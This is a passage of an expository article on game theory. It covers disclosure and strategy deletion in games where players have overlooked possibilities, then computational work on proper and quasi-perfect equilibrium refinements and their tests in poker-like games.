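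Caution can also make a disclosure more informative. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example from Ozbay in which an announcer and a decision maker always receive the same payoff.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **State 2** | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **State 3** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The decision maker has thought only of state 1. The announcer knows either which state will occur or that all three are equally likely, and can mention state 2, state 3, both or neither. If the announcer is certain of state 1 and mentions neither, the decision maker chooses Left, which has a payoff of 3. Mentioning state 2 would risk a choice of Middle, which has a payoff of 0, so a cautious announcer would not mention it.

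A decision maker who hears only about state 2 can therefore conclude that state 1 is not certain. The decision maker now believes that either state 2 is certain or the two states are equally likely. Middle is best in both cases. If the two states are equally likely, it yields 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 from Left and 2 from Right. If the announcer mentions both new states, the decision maker concludes that all three are equally likely and chooses Right, which yields 2, compared with an average of 5/3 from either Left or Middle.

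The same reasoning explains why sellers disclose the quality of their goods. Suppose a seller can certify that quality lies in some range, and buyers buy more when they think quality is higher. A seller with the best quality certifies it exactly, because a vaguer certificate might reduce sales. Buyers then know that a vague certificate does not come from the best seller, so the next-best seller has a reason to be exact too, and so on down. Buyers end up assuming the lowest quality the certificate allows. Without caution, a buyer could instead assume the highest.

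This reasoning can fail if the buyer has overlooked part of what determines quality. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues, a feature that the buyer has never thought of makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality product worse. A seller whose product has the feature mentions it if the product is high quality and keeps quiet if it is low quality. In the second case, the buyer buys more than they would if they knew about the feature, because they cannot be suspicious about a missing certificate without knowing that there is something to certify. Heifetz and colleagues report that an experiment by Li and Schipper gave this prediction some support.

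Caution can conflict with forward induction. In another of their examples, player 1 can take a sure payoff of 6 or make one of two moves that let player 2 choose. One of these moves also yields 6 for player 1 if player 2 responds sensibly, while the other makes sense only if player 2 is likely to respond foolishly. If player 1 gives up the sure 6, player 2 would normally infer that player 1 chose the move that relies on a sensible response. But a cautious player 1 would prefer the sure 6 to that move, so under prudent rationalizability player 2 infers that player 1 chose the move that relies on a foolish one. Heifetz and colleagues find both inferences reasonable and doubt that any single definition can settle such cases.

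### Deleting strategies when pictures differ

Looking for dominated strategies is often easier than working through every possible belief. Schipper (2026), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, shows how to do this when players have different views of the game, building on an earlier version by Meier and Schipper (2023). A strategy is conditionally strictly dominated if, at some information set it allows play to reach, another strategy does better whatever the other players did to get there. Repeatedly deleting such strategies leaves exactly the extensive-form rationalizable ones.

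Unawareness adds a complication, because strategies deleted in a smaller picture of the game are also deleted in the larger ones. If the incumbent knows only about Route 1, accommodating an entrant is conditionally dominated. It isn't dominated in the full game, because accommodating is better against Route 2. But an entrant who knows that the incumbent has overlooked Route 2 should still delete every strategy in which the incumbent accommodates while unaware of it.

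Schipper proves a similar result for prudent rationalizability, using weak dominance instead of strict dominance. In ordinary games, theorists can delete weakly dominated strategies using only the payoff table. With unawareness, they also need to know how a player pictures the game at each information set, which they have to get from the game trees. Kohlberg and Mertens's view that the payoff table contains everything relevant to strategy therefore does not fully hold in games with unawareness.

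Heifetz and colleagues conjectured that every outcome of prudent rationalizability is also an outcome of extensive-form rationalizability. Schipper's theorem and a 2024 result by Catonini about ordinary games together show that this is false, so adding caution can allow outcomes that extensive-form rationalizability rules out.

Conditional dominance also has practical uses. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) lists applications that include Pram and Schipper's method for helping a group reach an efficient decision. As Schipper describes it, a mediator collects everyone's reports, tells the whole group about any possibility someone mentioned, and asks them to report again in more detail.

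Other theorists have asked what players must believe for these solutions to make sense. According to Schipper, Guarino showed in 2020 that extensive-form rationalizability under unawareness follows from rationality and common strong belief in rationality, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi had shown for ordinary games. In 2022, Perea based an account of simultaneous games on common belief in rationality. In both accounts, a player is rational if they choose well given their own picture of the game, so players can believe in one another's rationality even when they know that someone has overlooked something.

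### A game that cannot be repeated

Rational play can reveal an unforeseen move, and then the players cannot play the same game again. Schipper shows this with a principal who can do a job alone or delegate it to an agent. If she delegates, the agent chooses A, B or C, but the principal has never thought of C. Schipper's 2018 version of the paper gives these payoffs.

| What happens | Principal | Agent |
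|---|---|---|
| **Principal works alone** | 1 | 7 |
| **Principal delegates, agent chooses A** | 10 | 5 |
| **Principal delegates, agent chooses B** | 5 | 6 |
| **Principal delegates, agent chooses C** | 0 | 10 |

The principal expects at least 5 from delegating, so she delegates. The agent chooses C, which leaves her with 0. The next time, she knows about C and works alone for a payoff of 1. Schipper notes that all the solution concepts proposed for games with unawareness predict delegation followed by C. He objects to calling this an equilibrium, because it could never be the settled result of repeated play.

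Schipper models a discovery process. After each play, the theorist replaces the game with a new version that has the same moves and payoffs, but in which the players start out aware of whatever they have discovered. He distinguishes discovery from learning, in which people rule out possibilities they had already considered. Since players never forget a discovery and a finite game has finitely many versions, the process eventually reaches a version in which play reveals nothing new, which Schipper calls a self-confirming game.

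Players in this model care only about their payoff in the current play. The agent in the example would choose C even if he cared about the future, because getting 10 once and 7 each time after that is better than getting 6 every time from B.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player's awareness and beliefs stay the same throughout play, nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs, and the player's strategy is optimal, given those beliefs, at every information set they actually reach. Players may be wrong about what would happen off the path of play, so in ordinary games self-confirming equilibrium is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. The principal's original game has no self-confirming equilibrium, because rational play makes her aware of C.

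Schipper proves that players who start in any finite game with unawareness can reach a self-confirming game by choosing extensive-form rationalizable strategies at every stage. That game has a self-confirming equilibrium in which they still use only such strategies. The theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in the original game.

### Settling with different pictures

Players can reach a self-confirming equilibrium without discovering everything. Suppose the incumbent in the two-route game has overlooked Route 2 and the entrant has no way to mention it. The entrant then stays out every time. Nothing makes the incumbent think of Route 2, so the two firms can continue indefinitely with different understandings of the game. If an entrant entered by Route 2, perhaps because it wrongly thought the incumbent knew about it, the incumbent would fight and get −1 instead of the 0 it expected. Schipper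 assumes that players always learn their own payoffs, so the incumbent would then discover its mistake.

In Schipper's own example, both players end up worse off because they are aware of different actions. The principal knows that if the agent chose A, she could take a further action that would give both of them their best result. The agent has never thought of that action, so he chooses C. The principal discovers C and stops delegating, and the agent never learns about her further action. She would like to tell him, but she can't do so within the game. If he had once chosen A by mistake, he would have discovered her further action, and they could have settled on the result that is best for both.

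A player who suspects they are unaware of something may experiment on purpose. Schipper describes two players with the same interests. The first can end the game with a payoff of 4 for each, or take another action that seems to guarantee 3, which they would normally never choose. But that action could let the second player make a better move that the first has never thought of. If the first player suspects that something good might follow and values it at more than 4, the action becomes worth trying, and the first player discovers the move. Such a suspicion can survive in a self-confirming equilibrium only if the player decides not to investigate it further.

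## Can refined strategies be computed, and do they gain against opponents who err?

The rules of poker list every move, so programmers can use the classical refinements to prepare software for unexpected moves. Most of this work concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Each of these games has a value, the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. Any equilibrium strategy secures at least this value against any opponent. Farina and Sandholm, in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (2021), point out that empty threats cannot occur in such games, because no action hurts both players. A refinement can still help a player win more than the value when the opponent makes a mistake.

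A variant of matching pennies shows how. One player hides a penny heads up or tails up. The other can either grab the penny or guess which side is up and win it if the guess is right. The table shows how much the hider loses.

| | Guess heads | Guess tails | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide heads** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hide tails** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A sensible opponent grabs the penny, so every way of hiding it is part of a Nash equilibrium. Every way also passes the trembling-hand test, because the hider has no reason to prefer either side if the opponent is equally likely to guess either one by mistake.

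Only an even mix of heads and tails is proper, because properness requires worse mistakes to be far rarer than milder ones. If the hider chose heads more often, guessing tails would be the opponent's worse mistake, so almost all mistaken guesses would be heads, and the hider would do better to hide tails. With the even mix, the hider keeps the penny half the time whichever side the opponent guesses. A hider who chose heads 90% of the time would keep it only 10% of the time against an opponent who guessed heads.

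This comparison assumes that the opponent has already decided to guess. But hiding heads more often makes guessing heads a smaller mistake, which could tempt the opponent to make it. In the quantal response model with λ at 10, the hider keeps the penny about 0.7% of the time with the even mix and 2.7% with the 90% mix, if the opponent knows how often the hider picks each side. The proper strategy protects the hider best once the opponent makes a mistake, but another strategy may lead to more mistakes.

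Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games* (2006), study the same game with the roles reversed and solve it with a procedure that goes back to Melvin Dresher. The procedure first finds all of a player's strategies that guarantee the value. Then, assuming the opponent makes a mistake from which one of these strategies could profit, it keeps the strategies with the largest guaranteed gain. It repeats this second step until the remaining strategies are equally good. In the penny-grabbing game, the first step keeps every way of hiding, and the second keeps only the even mix, which gains half a penny from either guess.

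Van Damme proved that applying Dresher's procedure to both players produces a proper equilibrium. But the original procedure lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the payoff table. Miltersen and Sørensen instead describe the set by its linear constraints. Their version solves a series of linear programs (problems of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints), and the number of programs grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

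### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also provide one for every yes-or-no problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. One such problem is deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

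Finding a Nash equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because Nash proved that one always exists. His proof uses a fixed point, a point that a function leaves unchanged, and computer scientists classify equilibrium problems by the functions involved. Problems in the class PPAD reduce to finding a fixed point of a function made of linear pieces. In the class FIXP, the function may also multiply variables together. The solution may then involve irrational numbers, so algorithms look for a point within a chosen distance of it.

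Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXP-complete with three or more, meaning that in each case the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium* (Hansen and Lund, 2018) explains that a refinement in the same class is therefore no harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. Proper equilibria of payoff tables belong to these classes.

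### From tables to trees

A game tree can have an enormous payoff table. A player with 30 information sets and two actions at each has more than a billion complete plans, and proper equilibrium requires ranking all of them by payoff.

Quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players ignore their own future mistakes, avoids this ranking but can still fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen show this with a game called "penny matching on Christmas morning". Bob hides a penny, and Alice wins it if she guesses which side is up. Before she guesses, Bob can also give her another penny as a gift, which he has no reason to do. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Alice always guesses heads after a gift. If Bob hid tails, she then wins only the gift, whereas guessing heads or tails with equal probability would win her half a penny more on average. Properness requires her to guess with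 equal probability. If she always guessed heads, Bob would lose less by giving a gift after hiding tails than after hiding heads, so she should expect tails and guess that instead.

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that finding a proper equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of the game tree, even when the ranking is over complete plans. The problem is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXP-complete with three or more. Miltersen and Sørensen first raised the question in 2008.

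Myerson's condition is easy to meet in a small table by ranking the strategies, but game trees have too many plans to rank. Zhang and colleagues show that even working out how often such a ranking picks a particular move can be as hard as counting the sets of items that fit within a weight limit. They avoid this with an algorithm that ranks individual moves instead. Suppose a player makes two separate decisions and would lose more from a mistake at the second. The algorithm gives the first mistake probability ε and the second mistake probability ε².

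These two probabilities do not determine how often the player makes both mistakes. One can take a tiny probability from each plan with a single mistake, then add that amount to the plan with both mistakes and to the plan with none. The total probability of each mistake stays the same. Such adjustments are enough to put all four plans in Myerson's order, and a similar argument works for larger trees. The algorithm never has to list the plans, because it is enough that a suitable arrangement exists.

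Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently found a related way to replace plans with sequences of moves. Their algorithms start from the equilibrium of an easier game and follow it as they gradually change that game into the original.

Some compact descriptions of games don't allow such a shortcut. In a polytope game, linear constraints describe each player's strategies. For example, they can describe the routes drivers choose through a road network. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding a proper equilibrium of a polytope game is NP-hard, even with two players who always receive the same payoff.

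Their proof turns a list of numbers into a game. In every proper equilibrium of this game, player 2 chooses 1 if the list can be split into two groups with equal sums, and 0 if it cannot. Player 1's second-best plans correspond to the equal splits, if any exist, and the next best is a special plan. Properness makes the special plan far less likely than any plan that corresponds to an equal split, so player 2's best choice depends on whether an equal split exists. The problem is hard because the equilibrium can depend on whether one extremely rare kind of mistake is possible.

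*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one function, the potential, changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who switches strategy. Traffic games, where drivers slow one another down, are an example. Potential games always have an equilibrium in pure strategies. Finding one is complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. Finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is also PLS-complete when the payoff tables are described compactly. In traffic games where all drivers have the same routes available, an algorithm can find a pure perfect equilibrium in polynomial time.

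Reaching a refined equilibrium by trial and error can be much slower. In some potential games, players who keep switching to best responses reach a Nash equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one. In others, the reverse is true. Making slips very unlikely also doesn't guarantee that strategies will be close to a perfect equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues describe three-player games in which some strategies meet Selten's condition with ε as small as 1/2^(2ⁿ), where n grows with the size of the game, but are still far from every perfect equilibrium.

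### Ordering actions with 1, ε and ε²

Two-player zero-sum game trees are easier, because linear programs can solve them. Ganzfried gives a polynomial-time algorithm for extensive-form proper equilibrium, which ranks mistakes separately at each information set. Researchers had already found polynomial-time algorithms for eight other equilibrium refinements in these games, including sequential, quasi-perfect and normal-form proper equilibrium.

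At an information set with three actions, Ganzfried's algorithm uses the weights 1, ε and ε², scaled to add up to 1. If ε is 0.01, the probabilities are about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. The player may assign them to the actions in any order, or use an average of several such assignments. Maximising the expected payoff gives better actions higher probabilities, because if a worse action had a higher probability than a better one, swapping the two would increase the payoff. Ten actions have 3,628,800 orders, but the algorithm can represent all of them and their averages with a ten-by-ten grid of variables.

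The equilibrium is the limit as ε shrinks to zero, but choosing a tiny ε is impractical. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018), found that an earlier method for quasi-perfect equilibrium needed an ε of about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³ for a small version of Leduc poker, a simplified card game. They instead start with a moderate ε and check whether the form of the solution would stay optimal for every smaller value. If not, they halve ε and try again.

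In the largest version of Leduc poker tested, computing the refined equilibrium took about 52 seconds, while two earlier methods had not finished after six hours. Computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium took about 5 seconds. Ganzfried's algorithm also has to find the right choices at positions whose probability approaches zero, which it does by taking the limit of the ratio of each move's probability to the probability of reaching the position.

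Like Selten's version of perfection, this refinement makes players allow for their own later slips, so it is not the best choice for a program that always makes the move it chose.

### Refinements for fallible opponents

Farina and Sandholm designed one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium for a machine that carries out its strategy perfectly against an opponent who may make mistakes. The machine plays a best response to an opponent who errs slightly, and the equilibrium is the limit as the opponent's mistakes vanish. Since the machine's own strategies need no minimum probabilities, the calculation is simpler and usually four to five times as fast as for ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium. In a poker endgame with more than 21 million possible endings, the program computed one-sided strategies for both players, but numerical errors stopped it from computing an ordinary quasi-perfect strategy for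 one of them.

Farina and Sandholm show that the concept is unsuitable outside zero-sum games, using an example with the same payoffs as the simple entry game. If the machine is the entrant, it never enters by mistake, so the incumbent can still threaten to fight.

In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022), Ganzfried defines a refinement of the same name that considers mistakes in the probabilities of actions everyone can see, without requiring mistakes in every hidden choice. In poker, for example, players see an unusual bet but not the cards behind it. This refinement would remove the threat in the two-route entry game, because only the decision to enter is visible and the hidden choice of route need not be a mistake.

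### Do refined strategies win more?

Farina and colleagues note that Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used no refinement. Their experiments with Leduc poker, Goofspiel (a bidding card game) and another small poker game measured only computing times. They cite a 2014 study by Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý that tested refined strategies against two models of opponents who make mistakes. In two small poker games, equilibria that were only required to avoid dominated strategies did as well as quasi-perfect ones. Farina and colleagues argue that this will not hold in general, because few poker strategies are dominated when the opponent might make a mistake later.

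Farina and Sandholm tested one-sided quasi-perfect strategies in Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's dice and an endgame from Libratus's match. They generated imperfect opponents with counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that plays against itself and learns how much better other choices would have done. Its strategies improve with practice, so those saved at different stages served as opponents of different strengths. For comparison, they used ordinary Nash equilibria from two commercial solvers.

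The refined strategies usually won more than the ordinary equilibria. Their largest advantages ranged from around 1% of the game's value in Goofspiel to several hundred percent for one player in the poker endgame, though such percentages can look large when a game's value is close to zero. In Liar's dice, the ordinary equilibria sometimes did better against the mistakes these opponents made. Farina and Sandholm call their experiment a "first smoke test" and caution that it does not prove an advantage against humans.

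In *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2024) report improvements of several orders of magnitude in average regret over all information sets in poker-like games. Regret at an information set is how much a player could gain by choosing better there, even if play would rarely reach it. Average regret is a good measure of whether a strategy is prepared for mistakes, but not of how much the strategy would win from an opponent who seldom makes them.

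The work of Bernasconi and colleagues also shows that refinement differs from quantal response. Their algorithm combines slips with a smoothing term like the one in quantal response equilibrium. If the slips vanish before the smoothing does, the result may fail Selten's test, so they make the smoothing vanish faster.

A refinement can even help against an opponent who makes no mistakes. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) study programs that prepare a rough strategy, called a blueprint, for the whole game and recalculate part of that strategy during play. To stay safe, the program solves an artificial "gadget" game in which the opponent may choose how play reached the current position.

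For example, suppose player 2 secretly picks heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 by matching it and nothing by failing to match. Player 1 can also forfeit and lose 1, which is always worse. Suppose also that the blueprint forfeits half the time. A common form of the gadget game lets player 2 either continue or take the result that the blueprint would have given. Player 1 only has to make continuing no better for player 2 than taking that result, and the blueprint already does this, so forfeiting half the time is an equilibrium strategy in the gadget game. In the real game, player 2 doesn't have that option, and player 1 forfeits half the time.

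Kubíček and colleagues fix this by giving every choice that leads back into the real game a small probability. They tested the method in Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Liar's dice, using blueprints from different stages of learning and random ones. In some cases, it more than halved the amount a perfect opponent could gain. They also played different methods against one another in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. A refined version that used the blueprint to set the small probabilities did consistently well in both games, but its opponents were other equilibrium-seeking programs, not players who blundered.

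All of these methods need a full list of moves. Ganzfried's theorem requires the whole game tree, and an action missing from the tree gets no weight. To make the Libratus endgame manageable, Farina and Sandholm included fewer bet sizes than Libratus had used. If an opponent made one of the omitted bets, the refined strategy would have no response.
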